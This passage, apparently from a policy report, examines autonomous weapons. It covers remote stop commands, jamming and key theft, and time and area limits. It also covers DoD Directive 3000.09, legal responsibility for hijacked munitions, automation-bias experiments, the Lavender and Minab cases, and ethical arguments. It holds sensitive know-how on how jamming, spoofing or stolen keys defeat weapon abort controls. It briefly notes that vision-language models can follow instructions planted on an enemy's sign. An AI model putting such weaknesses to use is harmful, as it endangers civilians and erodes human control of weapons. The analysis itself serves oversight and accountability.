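The munition could use its own camera to detect new arrivals, and abort if any vehicle stopped within, say, 30 metres of the target. But its software could miss the car, and an enemy could protect every lorry by keeping a civilian car next to it, although using civilians as shields is illegal. A human operator could weigh the lorry's importance against the likely deaths. Software cannot yet do this reliably. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of research on trust in autonomous weapons, found no practical method for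 reproducing the judgements that proportionality requires.

### The remote stop command

A *stop command* lets a human call off an attack after launch. Hellander, in *Britain is racing to build killer drones*, argues that a human overseer should always be on hand to shut down a compromised drone before it does harm. Hellander runs a company that sells AI infrastructure and has worked with defence firms. However, anyone who can send a valid stop command can disarm the force.

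Engineers can build a munition's abort control in two ways. In one design, the munition continues unless it receives a stop command, so the attack goes ahead if an enemy jams that command. In the other, the munition continues only while it keeps receiving permission, so an enemy can end the attack by jamming alone. Authentication blocks forged messages in either design, but not jamming.

Authentication also fails if an enemy steals the secret keys from a captured munition or the ground control station. Cools and Maathuis say that encryption creates the problems of storing private keys safely and transmitting them safely by radio.

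The United States has long faced the same dilemma with nuclear missiles. It installs a remote destruct system for test flights but not on deployed missiles, partly because it fears an enemy could learn to trigger it.

A false stop command usually does less harm than a false order to attack, so an army could let one officer stop a munition but require two separate keys to give it a new target. This compromise is sensible for attack drones but riskier for interceptors, because a forged stop command to those defending a town could let the incoming drones through.

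None of this helps if an intruder already controls the software that is supposed to obey the stop command. One safeguard is a separate circuit, with its own receiver and key, that can disconnect the warhead's fuze whatever the main computer does. The machine could also detect the intrusion itself. Maathuis and Cools, in *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety*, describe ContainerDrone, a framework that switches a drone to a secure mode when it detects a breach of its security rules. They present it as a defence against attacks that overload the drone's computer. It might not detect a well-formed command sent with a stolen key, and an enemy who learned what triggers the secure mode could set it off.

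### Limits on time and area

Preset limits need no communications link, and the idea is older than radio-controlled weapons. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them. Under rules agreed in 1996, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

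For a loitering munition, a time limit also limits the area it can reach:

greatest area = π × (speed × time left)²

A munition flying at 25 metres per second with ten minutes left can reach any point within 15 km, an area of about 700 square kilometres. Halving the time cuts the area by three quarters. An area limit can be much tighter, such as one stretch of road, but it requires the munition to have an accurate position. If spoofing shifts the munition's reported position by 300 metres, the real boundary also shifts by 300 metres. A time limit is harder to attack from outside, provided the munition uses its own clock rather than satellite time.

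In the village example, the most useful limit would be on how long the approval stays valid. If it expired 60 seconds after the link failed, the munition would abort at minute three, just as the car arrived. If it expired after four minutes, the munition could still strike. A short expiry protects more civilians, but it also lets an enemy stop a strike by jamming the link for a minute. An intruder who controls the software may be able to change any of these limits, unless the engineers have put them in hardware that the main computer cannot alter.

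### The rule in Directive 3000.09

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons required designers of semi-autonomous weapons for uncrewed platforms to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon did not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon could still finish an approved attack, so the munition in the village would have complied.

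The Department of Defense left that sentence out when it replaced the directive in 2023. The practical effect is smaller than it looks, because a drone with a mode for choosing new targets after losing its link would still count as autonomous, not semi-autonomous, and would generally need senior review, as it would have in 2012. But designers now have to work out from the definitions what to prevent, which the old sentence stated directly.

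Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 version also added a safeguard: it limits engagements in both time and area, while the old text limited them only in time. A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or get more input from an operator, so it has to stop if the link is down. The munition in the village is still within its time and area limits, so whether it must stop depends on whether the commander's intentions included a condition about civilians nearby.

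The 2012 text called for weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The new directive also drops this phrase from the requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the deletion because "control" covers both human judgement and the physical act of preventing harm. A Pentagon official told the group that the change was for technical accuracy and that "control" had raised questions about how it differs from judgement. The new directive still requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that interference by "unauthorized parties" could cause. The deletion is therefore stronger evidence that the Pentagon is reluctant to promise control than that a security rule is missing.

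According to Scharre, the old policy required people to be in the same place as defensive weapons that fire on their own under supervision, so that they could shut a weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new policy lets operators supervise these weapons over a network. Moving people away from the switch on the weapon, which needs no radio, makes the stop command depend on the network link.

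This is hard to reconcile with the directive's definitions. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* reproduces the full text, which requires that operators be able to end an engagement even when the weapon system fails, and lists jamming and cyber-attack among the causes of failure. Read literally, the definitions require a way for the operator to stop the weapon that works under jamming, which a radio command alone cannot guarantee.

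The Pentagon may change these rules again. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave it 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

### Who answers for a hijacked or deceived weapon

An intruder who takes over a munition and flies it into a market has deliberately attacked civilians, which is a war crime if it happens as part of an armed conflict, no matter who owned the weapon. A defender who spoofs an incoming drone to protect a power station may unintentionally send it into a block of flats. Whether the defender did wrong then depends on what they could have foreseen and what else they could have done.

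Proving who the intruder was can take months. After the attack on the KA-SAT satellite network in February 2022, Western governments did not publicly blame Russia until May. Intruders can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers.

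A weapon that explodes may destroy the best evidence of whether it was hijacked, and the weapon's owner usually holds the rest. The owner also has a motive to blame a hacker for its own mistake, so its claim of hijacking deserves little weight unless it lets outsiders examine its records of commands and software changes.

A commander can be at fault even if nobody identifies the intruder. The duty of precaution, set out in detail in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm where feasible. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. In the village, nobody can learn this after the link fails, so the duty applies mainly to decisions made before launch, such as how long an approval stays valid. A commander who expects jamming but still lets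 an approval last 30 minutes on a busy road has taken a risk that a shorter limit would have reduced.

The same reasoning applies to security. A commander who flies munitions after testers have reported that anyone can send them commands has ignored a feasible precaution. A commander who loses a munition to an unknown flaw after it passed serious tests has probably done what the law requires. Even the careless commander may escape a war crimes conviction, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Command responsibility is little help, since it covers crimes by a commander's subordinates, and the intruder is not one. Military discipline is a more likely way to hold the careless commander accountable.

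In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual test for state responsibility. The act must be attributable to the state and must breach one of its obligations. If an intruder who takes over a weapon and carries out a strike is a soldier of another state, or acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, that state is responsible for the strike. The state that owned the weapon is not responsible for the intruder's act, but it may be responsible for failing to secure the weapon.

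If an enemy deceives the crew into firing at a bus, the shot is still an act of the crew's state. Lawyers disagree about whether the state breaches an obligation if the mistake was honest and reasonable. The state could also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance impossible. That defence fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or the state had accepted the risk. A government that fielded a weapon despite warnings about its security would struggle to use this defence.

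A court may not need to identify the intruder to find a state liable. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. By analogy, a state might be liable for deaths if it kept flying munitions it knew an intruder could control. No court has yet ruled on such a case.

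A supplier that left a known flaw in its software may be hard to sue because American law protects military contractors. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a maker is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. The last condition gives companies a reason to report flaws.

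Civilians harmed in combat can also struggle to win compensation in court. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Some of the victims' families sued the US government and the companies that had made the ship's Aegis air-defence system, but an American appeals court rejected their claims in 1992. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. A government could make similar payments after an intruder takes over one of its machines, without waiting to identify the intruder.

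## Whether human supervisors keep control

A supervisor can lose control of a weapon even when the radio link works and nobody has broken into the software. If an officer approves every target a program recommends, without the time or knowledge to question it, the officer is formally in the loop, but the recommendations in effect determine the targets. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore call for *meaningful human control*, which requires humans to understand, direct and be accountable for each use of force.

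### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They then treated the machine as part of that process.

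The first condition is *tracking*, which requires the machine and the people using it to respond together to the human reasons that matter and to the relevant facts. For example, the system would detect children at a target and the attack would change, but it would not report children who weren't there. A system can give correct answers and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

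The second condition, *tracing*, requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one designer or user who understood it and accepted responsibility for its effects. That person need not be at the controls when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander who fields a weapon without finding out what it can recognise may be responsible for a later strike that nobody could stop. Users have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them act as they should, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

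The two conditions do not settle whose reasons count when an operator, a commander and a legislator disagree, and a system under meaningful control can still serve a bad purpose. Some legal scholars want a stricter rule requiring a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think NATO's existing targeting procedures provide enough control.

For an officer reviewing a recommendation to strike a warehouse, the conditions translate into four practical requirements.

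| Requirement | What the officer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence and ask a question | Forty more targets are waiting |
| Information | Recent images and sources other than the program's label | The screen shows "weapons store" but not that the label is ten years old |
| Understanding | Knowledge of what the program checks and what it does not | The officer assumes it compares old labels with new images |
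| Authority | The power to refuse or delay without being punished | The commander has promised a certain number of strikes |

American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, instead calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NDTV says this falls far short of what campaigners want. The argument for "appropriate" is that the right level varies. A ship's gun firing at incoming missiles needs less human judgement for each shot than a strike in a town, and a commander can exercise some of that judgement beforehand by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

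Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept control from a distance, so the two standards are more similar than their slogans suggest. The main difference is that the tracking condition requires proof that the system responds to human reasons, while the directive's term "appropriate" sets no minimum. The directive does not cover decision-support software. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use, including this software, but that does not ensure that they understand the tools.

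### Experiments on machine advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system. Accidents cannot show how common automation bias is, but experiments give a better idea.

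*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a robot whose advice was random. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall the mark. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children.

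| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Identifications correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

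In the second experiment, participants who heard the robot disagree did worse than a coin toss. This can happen because there were only two possible answers, so if a person is right 65% of the time, a random adviser is wrong in 65% of the cases where it contradicts them.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their identifications in 65% of cases when a plain machine disagreed by text, and in 68% when a humanoid with gestures and facial expressions disagreed. Participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the killing seriously.

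The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not imitate military procedure. Participants also could not check the answer, because the mark had disappeared and they received no feedback on their own performance or the robot's. A real analyst can often zoom in or ask for another image. The results are most relevant to a reviewer who has only a few seconds and no evidence apart from what the machine provides.

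In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an easier task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on its shape. In most rounds they then received advice, which might be wrong. The adviser was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

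Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That rate can't be compared with those in Holbrook's experiments, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching measures reliance, and people who switch to a correct answer are using the advice well. The 16% estimate is less certain than the others because few participants had that much knowledge and experience.

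### A test with future officers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

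| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when the AI gave it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the best measure of automation bias, because it excludes rounds where the advice was right and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. By that measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They also used advice sensibly, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether it was human or AI.

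The rates for rejecting right advice look too high, because the analysis seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, although the paper describes leaving them out. A cadet who keeps a right answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected anything. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds had an AI adviser, so there should have been about 520 easier rounds with an adviser before any were left out. The analysis includes 516. This problem does not undermine the finding about wrong advice.

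The study cannot show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They faced no fatigue, enemy fire or pressure from a commander. The experiment also could not test errors of omission.

People can distrust machines and still rely on them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted a robot's moral judgement. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot's advice blindly. These findings are compatible with Holbrook's results, since people may reject a machine's ethics but trust it to identify what is in a picture. They may also be unaware of how much it influences them.

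Rejecting a machine's output can also kill civilians. In 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

### How many errors a review lets through

A review reduces the number of wrong targets only as far as reviewers catch errors:

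wrong targets approved = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of errors missed

If a program recommends 1,000 targets, 10% are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of the errors, the reviewers will approve 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 70 wrong targets. This assumes that they approve every error they miss and never reject a correct recommendation. They would approve 970 targets in all, about 7% of them wrong.

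| Recommendations wrong | Errors caught | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 30% | 970 | 70 |
| 10% | 90% | 910 | 10 |
| 5% | 10% | 995 | 45 |

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A better program may therefore make its reviewers less careful, as the last row illustrates. The improvement is still worthwhile in this example because the number of wrong targets falls from 70 to 45, but the reviewers correct only five errors instead of 30.

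A faster program can also cause more harm even if it is more accurate. If a slow staff produced 100 targets and 20% of them were wrong, approving them all without review would result in 20 wrong approvals, fewer than the 45 in the last row.

A second reviewer, like a second sensor, helps only if their mistakes differ from those of the first. If 70 errors remain after the first review, a second reviewer who independently catches 30% of them lets 49 through. A reviewer who relies on the same outdated database entry as the first may catch none.

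### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify people for assassination in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). Common Dreams writes that the account drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. It distinguishes Lavender, which marks people, from an earlier system called the Gospel, which marks buildings.

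The Lavender program identified 37,000 potential targets, according to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*. The +972 article excerpted by Longreads (2024) reports that the army broadly approved the use of Lavender's lists early in the war and did not require officers to check why the program had chosen a target or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. The article also says the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

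The Israeli military disputes this account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the military confirmed that intelligence officers use AI but said that the data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Sumability's press summary, *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, reports that the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes. Nover notes that the military did not deny that Lavender existed.

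The two sides may partly be describing the same practice, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name and then approves a strike has made the final decision. At that pace, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. But a check of whether the target is male would catch only women whom the program had marked by mistake and would miss every wrongly marked man.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, but the rate does not show how many of them the army attacked. Nobody outside the military has been able to test the rate, which also depends on what counts as membership of a militant group. The officers' accounts are serious evidence because the officers describe their own work, but the accounts are anonymous and cannot establish how every unit behaved.

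Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, describe as "likely incorrect" the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide. They attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If they are right, the main problem was policy. Officers who approve doubtful targets because their commanders have accepted a certain error rate are following instructions, and training them to resist automation bias would not change those instructions.

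### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll higher, at 168 to 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

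Within days of the strike on a girls' elementary school in Iran, American military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Defense Secretary Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the strike. By late September the Pentagon had not released its findings or publicly accepted responsibility, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

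Most of what is publicly known about the investigation comes from unnamed officials who took part in it. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

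Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Officials told Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times carried, that some staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

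| Claim | Public evidence by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Strong: weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess; US investigators reached the same view |
| Intelligence wrongly listed the school as military | Strong: officials' accounts, supported by satellite images |
| The target passed through Maven | Officials involved in the investigation |
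| Staff relied on Maven to catch old intelligence | The same officials; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| AI chose the school by itself or misread an image of it | None published |

The identification of the fragments comes from Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Its account of the AI's role relies on the same Bloomberg reporting as the Los Angeles Times, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

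On this evidence, the AI's part in the error is alleged but not established. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained. If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the target was sound. The aircraft experiments did not test that kind of error. Similar mistakes happened before AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners misidentified the building and checked it against databases with the embassy's old address.

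The Pentagon had also removed people who might have questioned the target. Hegseth had cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. These reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not binding. The White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished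 nothing for human rights".

The strike would fail the tracking condition because the decision to attack was not updated when the site changed. Tracing is also difficult, because Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data", while some of the staff apparently thought its software was checking those data.

### Helping reviewers catch errors

Software could have helped prevent the Minab strike by comparing the database entry with recent images. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Zee News reported that a person familiar with the work had told Bloomberg the functions had already caught some anomalies. However, nobody has published how many errors the functions miss or how often they raise false alarms.

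The potential gain is large because a good checker lets reviewers concentrate on doubtful cases. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A checker that flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones would flag 80 wrong targets and 45 right ones. Reviewers who had two minutes for each of the 1,000 targets could then spend 16 minutes on each of the 125 flagged ones. If the extra time lets them catch 90% of the flagged errors, they stop 72, and 28 wrong targets get through instead of 70.

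However, 20 of those 28 would be targets that the checker never flagged and no human examined. The checker would also need its own sources, or it would repeat the database's mistakes.

Other measures aim to make people think before they agree. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the AI gives its advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants answered first and most still changed their minds when the robot disagreed, so answering first is not enough. Reviewers also need evidence to defend their first answer, such as the date and source of each image.

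Removing the AI does not immediately restore independent judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased program kept making its errors after they lost access to it. The task was not military, but the result is a reason to give some cases to reviewers who have not seen the AI's output.

Armies can also measure how well their reviewers perform. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could plant known errors in exercises, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and count how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 30%, the commander can slow the work down or add staff. Training may help too, and the West Point results are encouraging, but cadets answering a survey are not under pressure from a commander waiting for 1,000 targets.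 In wartime, a reviewer who spots an error also needs the authority to delay the strike until someone has checked the target.

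## Whether machines may decide to use lethal force

Better reviews can help people keep control of a targeting program, but they don't settle whether armed forces may ever let a machine choose whom to kill without review. Critics object that such machines would judge badly, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for their mistakes, that being killed by one is degrading, that they cannot act for moral reasons, and that they would make war more common. Better engineering might answer the first objection, but the objections about dignity and moral reasons would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person.

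### Competence

The argument from competence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack is lawful only if the attacker can distinguish fighters from civilians and from people who are surrendering or badly wounded, and can judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
2. Machines cannot do this as well as soldiers can.
3. Armed forces should therefore not let machines choose whom to attack.

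In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey gives three reasons for the second premise. Sensors can detect a human being but reveal little about that person's role. Programmers need an exact definition of a civilian, but the law defines one only as a person who is not a combatant. Machines also lack the common sense to interpret a scene. The Harpy munition, for example, dives on radars but cannot distinguish an anti-aircraft battery's radar from one on the roof of a school. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) adds that distinguishing a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding human intentions.

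Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so that it harms as few civilians as possible, and the US military already has software for this. In his example, the software might cut the deaths at a school near the target from 200 children to 50. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all if 50 children would still die.

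Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, challenged the second premise in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) by comparing machines with soldiers as they actually behave. In a 2006 survey by the US Army's surgeon general, 17% of soldiers and marines in Iraq said that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) reports an Army finding that troops who were stressed, angry or grieving were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. These findings concern attitudes and admissions, so they show that soldiers fall short of the law, but not how often they kill unlawfully.

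Arkin argues that a robot could obey the law better than a soldier because it has no life to protect and feels neither fear nor anger. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal, whereas a robot can wait until the driver's behaviour is clearer. A robot also need not fit new information to what it already expects, a human failing that Arkin blames for the *Vincennes* shootdown. He writes that if machines did prove better than soldiers at obeying the law, there might even be a moral duty to use them.

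Sharkey replies that Arkin's software depends on recognition systems that do not yet exist. In one of Arkin's own examples, a robot aircraft spares a tank at the entrance to a cemetery full of civilians and later destroys another tank in a remote place. The software can make that choice only if it already has the information that the place is a cemetery and the people are civilians. A robot without emotions will not take revenge on a village, but it will also carry out a commander's order to destroy one unless someone has programmed it to refuse.

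Arkin and Sharkey disagree more about the future than about the present. Arkin says his goal is achievable "but not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations. He supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards. Sharkey thinks human-level discrimination may be impossible to compute.

| Task | What better technology could do | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
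| Detect people at night or through smoke | Most of it | Deliberate concealment |
| Recognise weapons, uniforms and raised hands | Much of it | Fighters in civilian clothes, armed civilians, surrenders out of view |
| Infer what someone intends | Some of it | The same movement can mean different things |
| Estimate how many civilians a blast would kill | Most of it | People inside buildings |
| Decide how many deaths a target is worth | None of it | No measurement gives the answer |

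Sharkey's second point is dated, because image models now learn categories from examples and nobody has to write a definition of a civilian in code. Vision-language models can also answer questions about a scene, but they still make mistakes that people would not, such as following instructions on a sign that an enemy has put up. Cools and Maathuis reviewed research up to 2023 and found that attempts to translate the law of war into software had mostly failed because of the law's complexity.

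The last row of the table differs from the others because experienced commanders disagree about it. Engineers could train a model on commanders' past decisions, or, before the mission, a commander could enter a maximum number of civilian deaths. Either way, people would make the value judgement in advance, without knowing who would be near the target.

### Responsibility

People are normally responsible only for what they can control. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this principle to machines in *The responsibility gap*. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator is responsible for the results, and if it does not, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and strands an executive for half an hour. He calls this a *responsibility gap*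 because the manufacturer could not have predicted the failure and the building's staff did nothing wrong.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, built an argument against autonomous weapons on the same idea:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who is fairly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, neither its designers, nor the commander, nor the machine is fairly responsible.
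3. It is therefore wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a minimum of respect for enemies. If nobody answers for killing them, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". For the second premise, he imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The designers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could choose badly. The commander did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer.

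Sparrow grants that if a weapon is "autonomous" only in the sense of being somewhat unpredictable, the commander who sends it accepts the risk, just as a gunner accepts that some shells will land off target. This covers the weapons that existed when he wrote, but his argument concerns machines that choose targets for reasons of their own. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be blamed themselves.

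Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings they committed. Giving a lethal task to a person or machine that is not competent to do it is negligence. This is a strong answer to Sparrow's second premise, that no one can be held responsible for killings by autonomous weapons, at least when the danger is foreseeable.

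Simpson and Müller also challenge the first premise, with examples of risks that societies already tolerate. Engineers build a bridge to withstand specified loads and weather. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is to blame, because making it stronger would have taken resources from better uses. Similarly, regulators may approve a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. The company may owe the victims compensation, but it did no wrong in selling the drug. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability a *tolerance level* and argue that public authorities should set one for autonomous weapons.

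They set two conditions. The risk of wrongful death to enemy civilians must be lower than it would be with an all-human force, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible. If soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in an operation and robots would wrongly kill 60 in the same one, the robots meet the first condition. Each civilian's risk before the operation is lower, although the attacking side's soldiers gain more because they face no risk.

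If there is time for a person to check each target, and doing so would reduce the deaths from 60 to 40, leaving out the check breaks the second condition. Simpson and Müller's reasoning therefore supports full autonomy mainly where a human check is impossible or does not help. Applying either condition requires reliable error rates for machines and soldiers, which armed forces rarely publish.

Even if someone is always responsible in principle, an inquiry may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas the nearest human operator may take the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the machine and its makers. Sharkey similarly argues that the commander who sends a robot on its mission may be blamed when the fault lies with the manufacturer, the programmer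 or the officials who chose to field it. The reprimand that an Army board reportedly recommended after a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant White may be an example.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A general who did so would have a strong reason to demand good tests. But accepting blame would not give the general control over the machine, so Sparrow could still object that punishing the general would be unfair.

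### Dignity

The argument from dignity would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon with a commander who accepted all the blame:

1. Killing people is compatible with their dignity only if a human being has considered whether they should die.
2. An autonomous weapon kills people whom no human being has considered.
3. Using one against people therefore violates their dignity, even if they are lawful targets.

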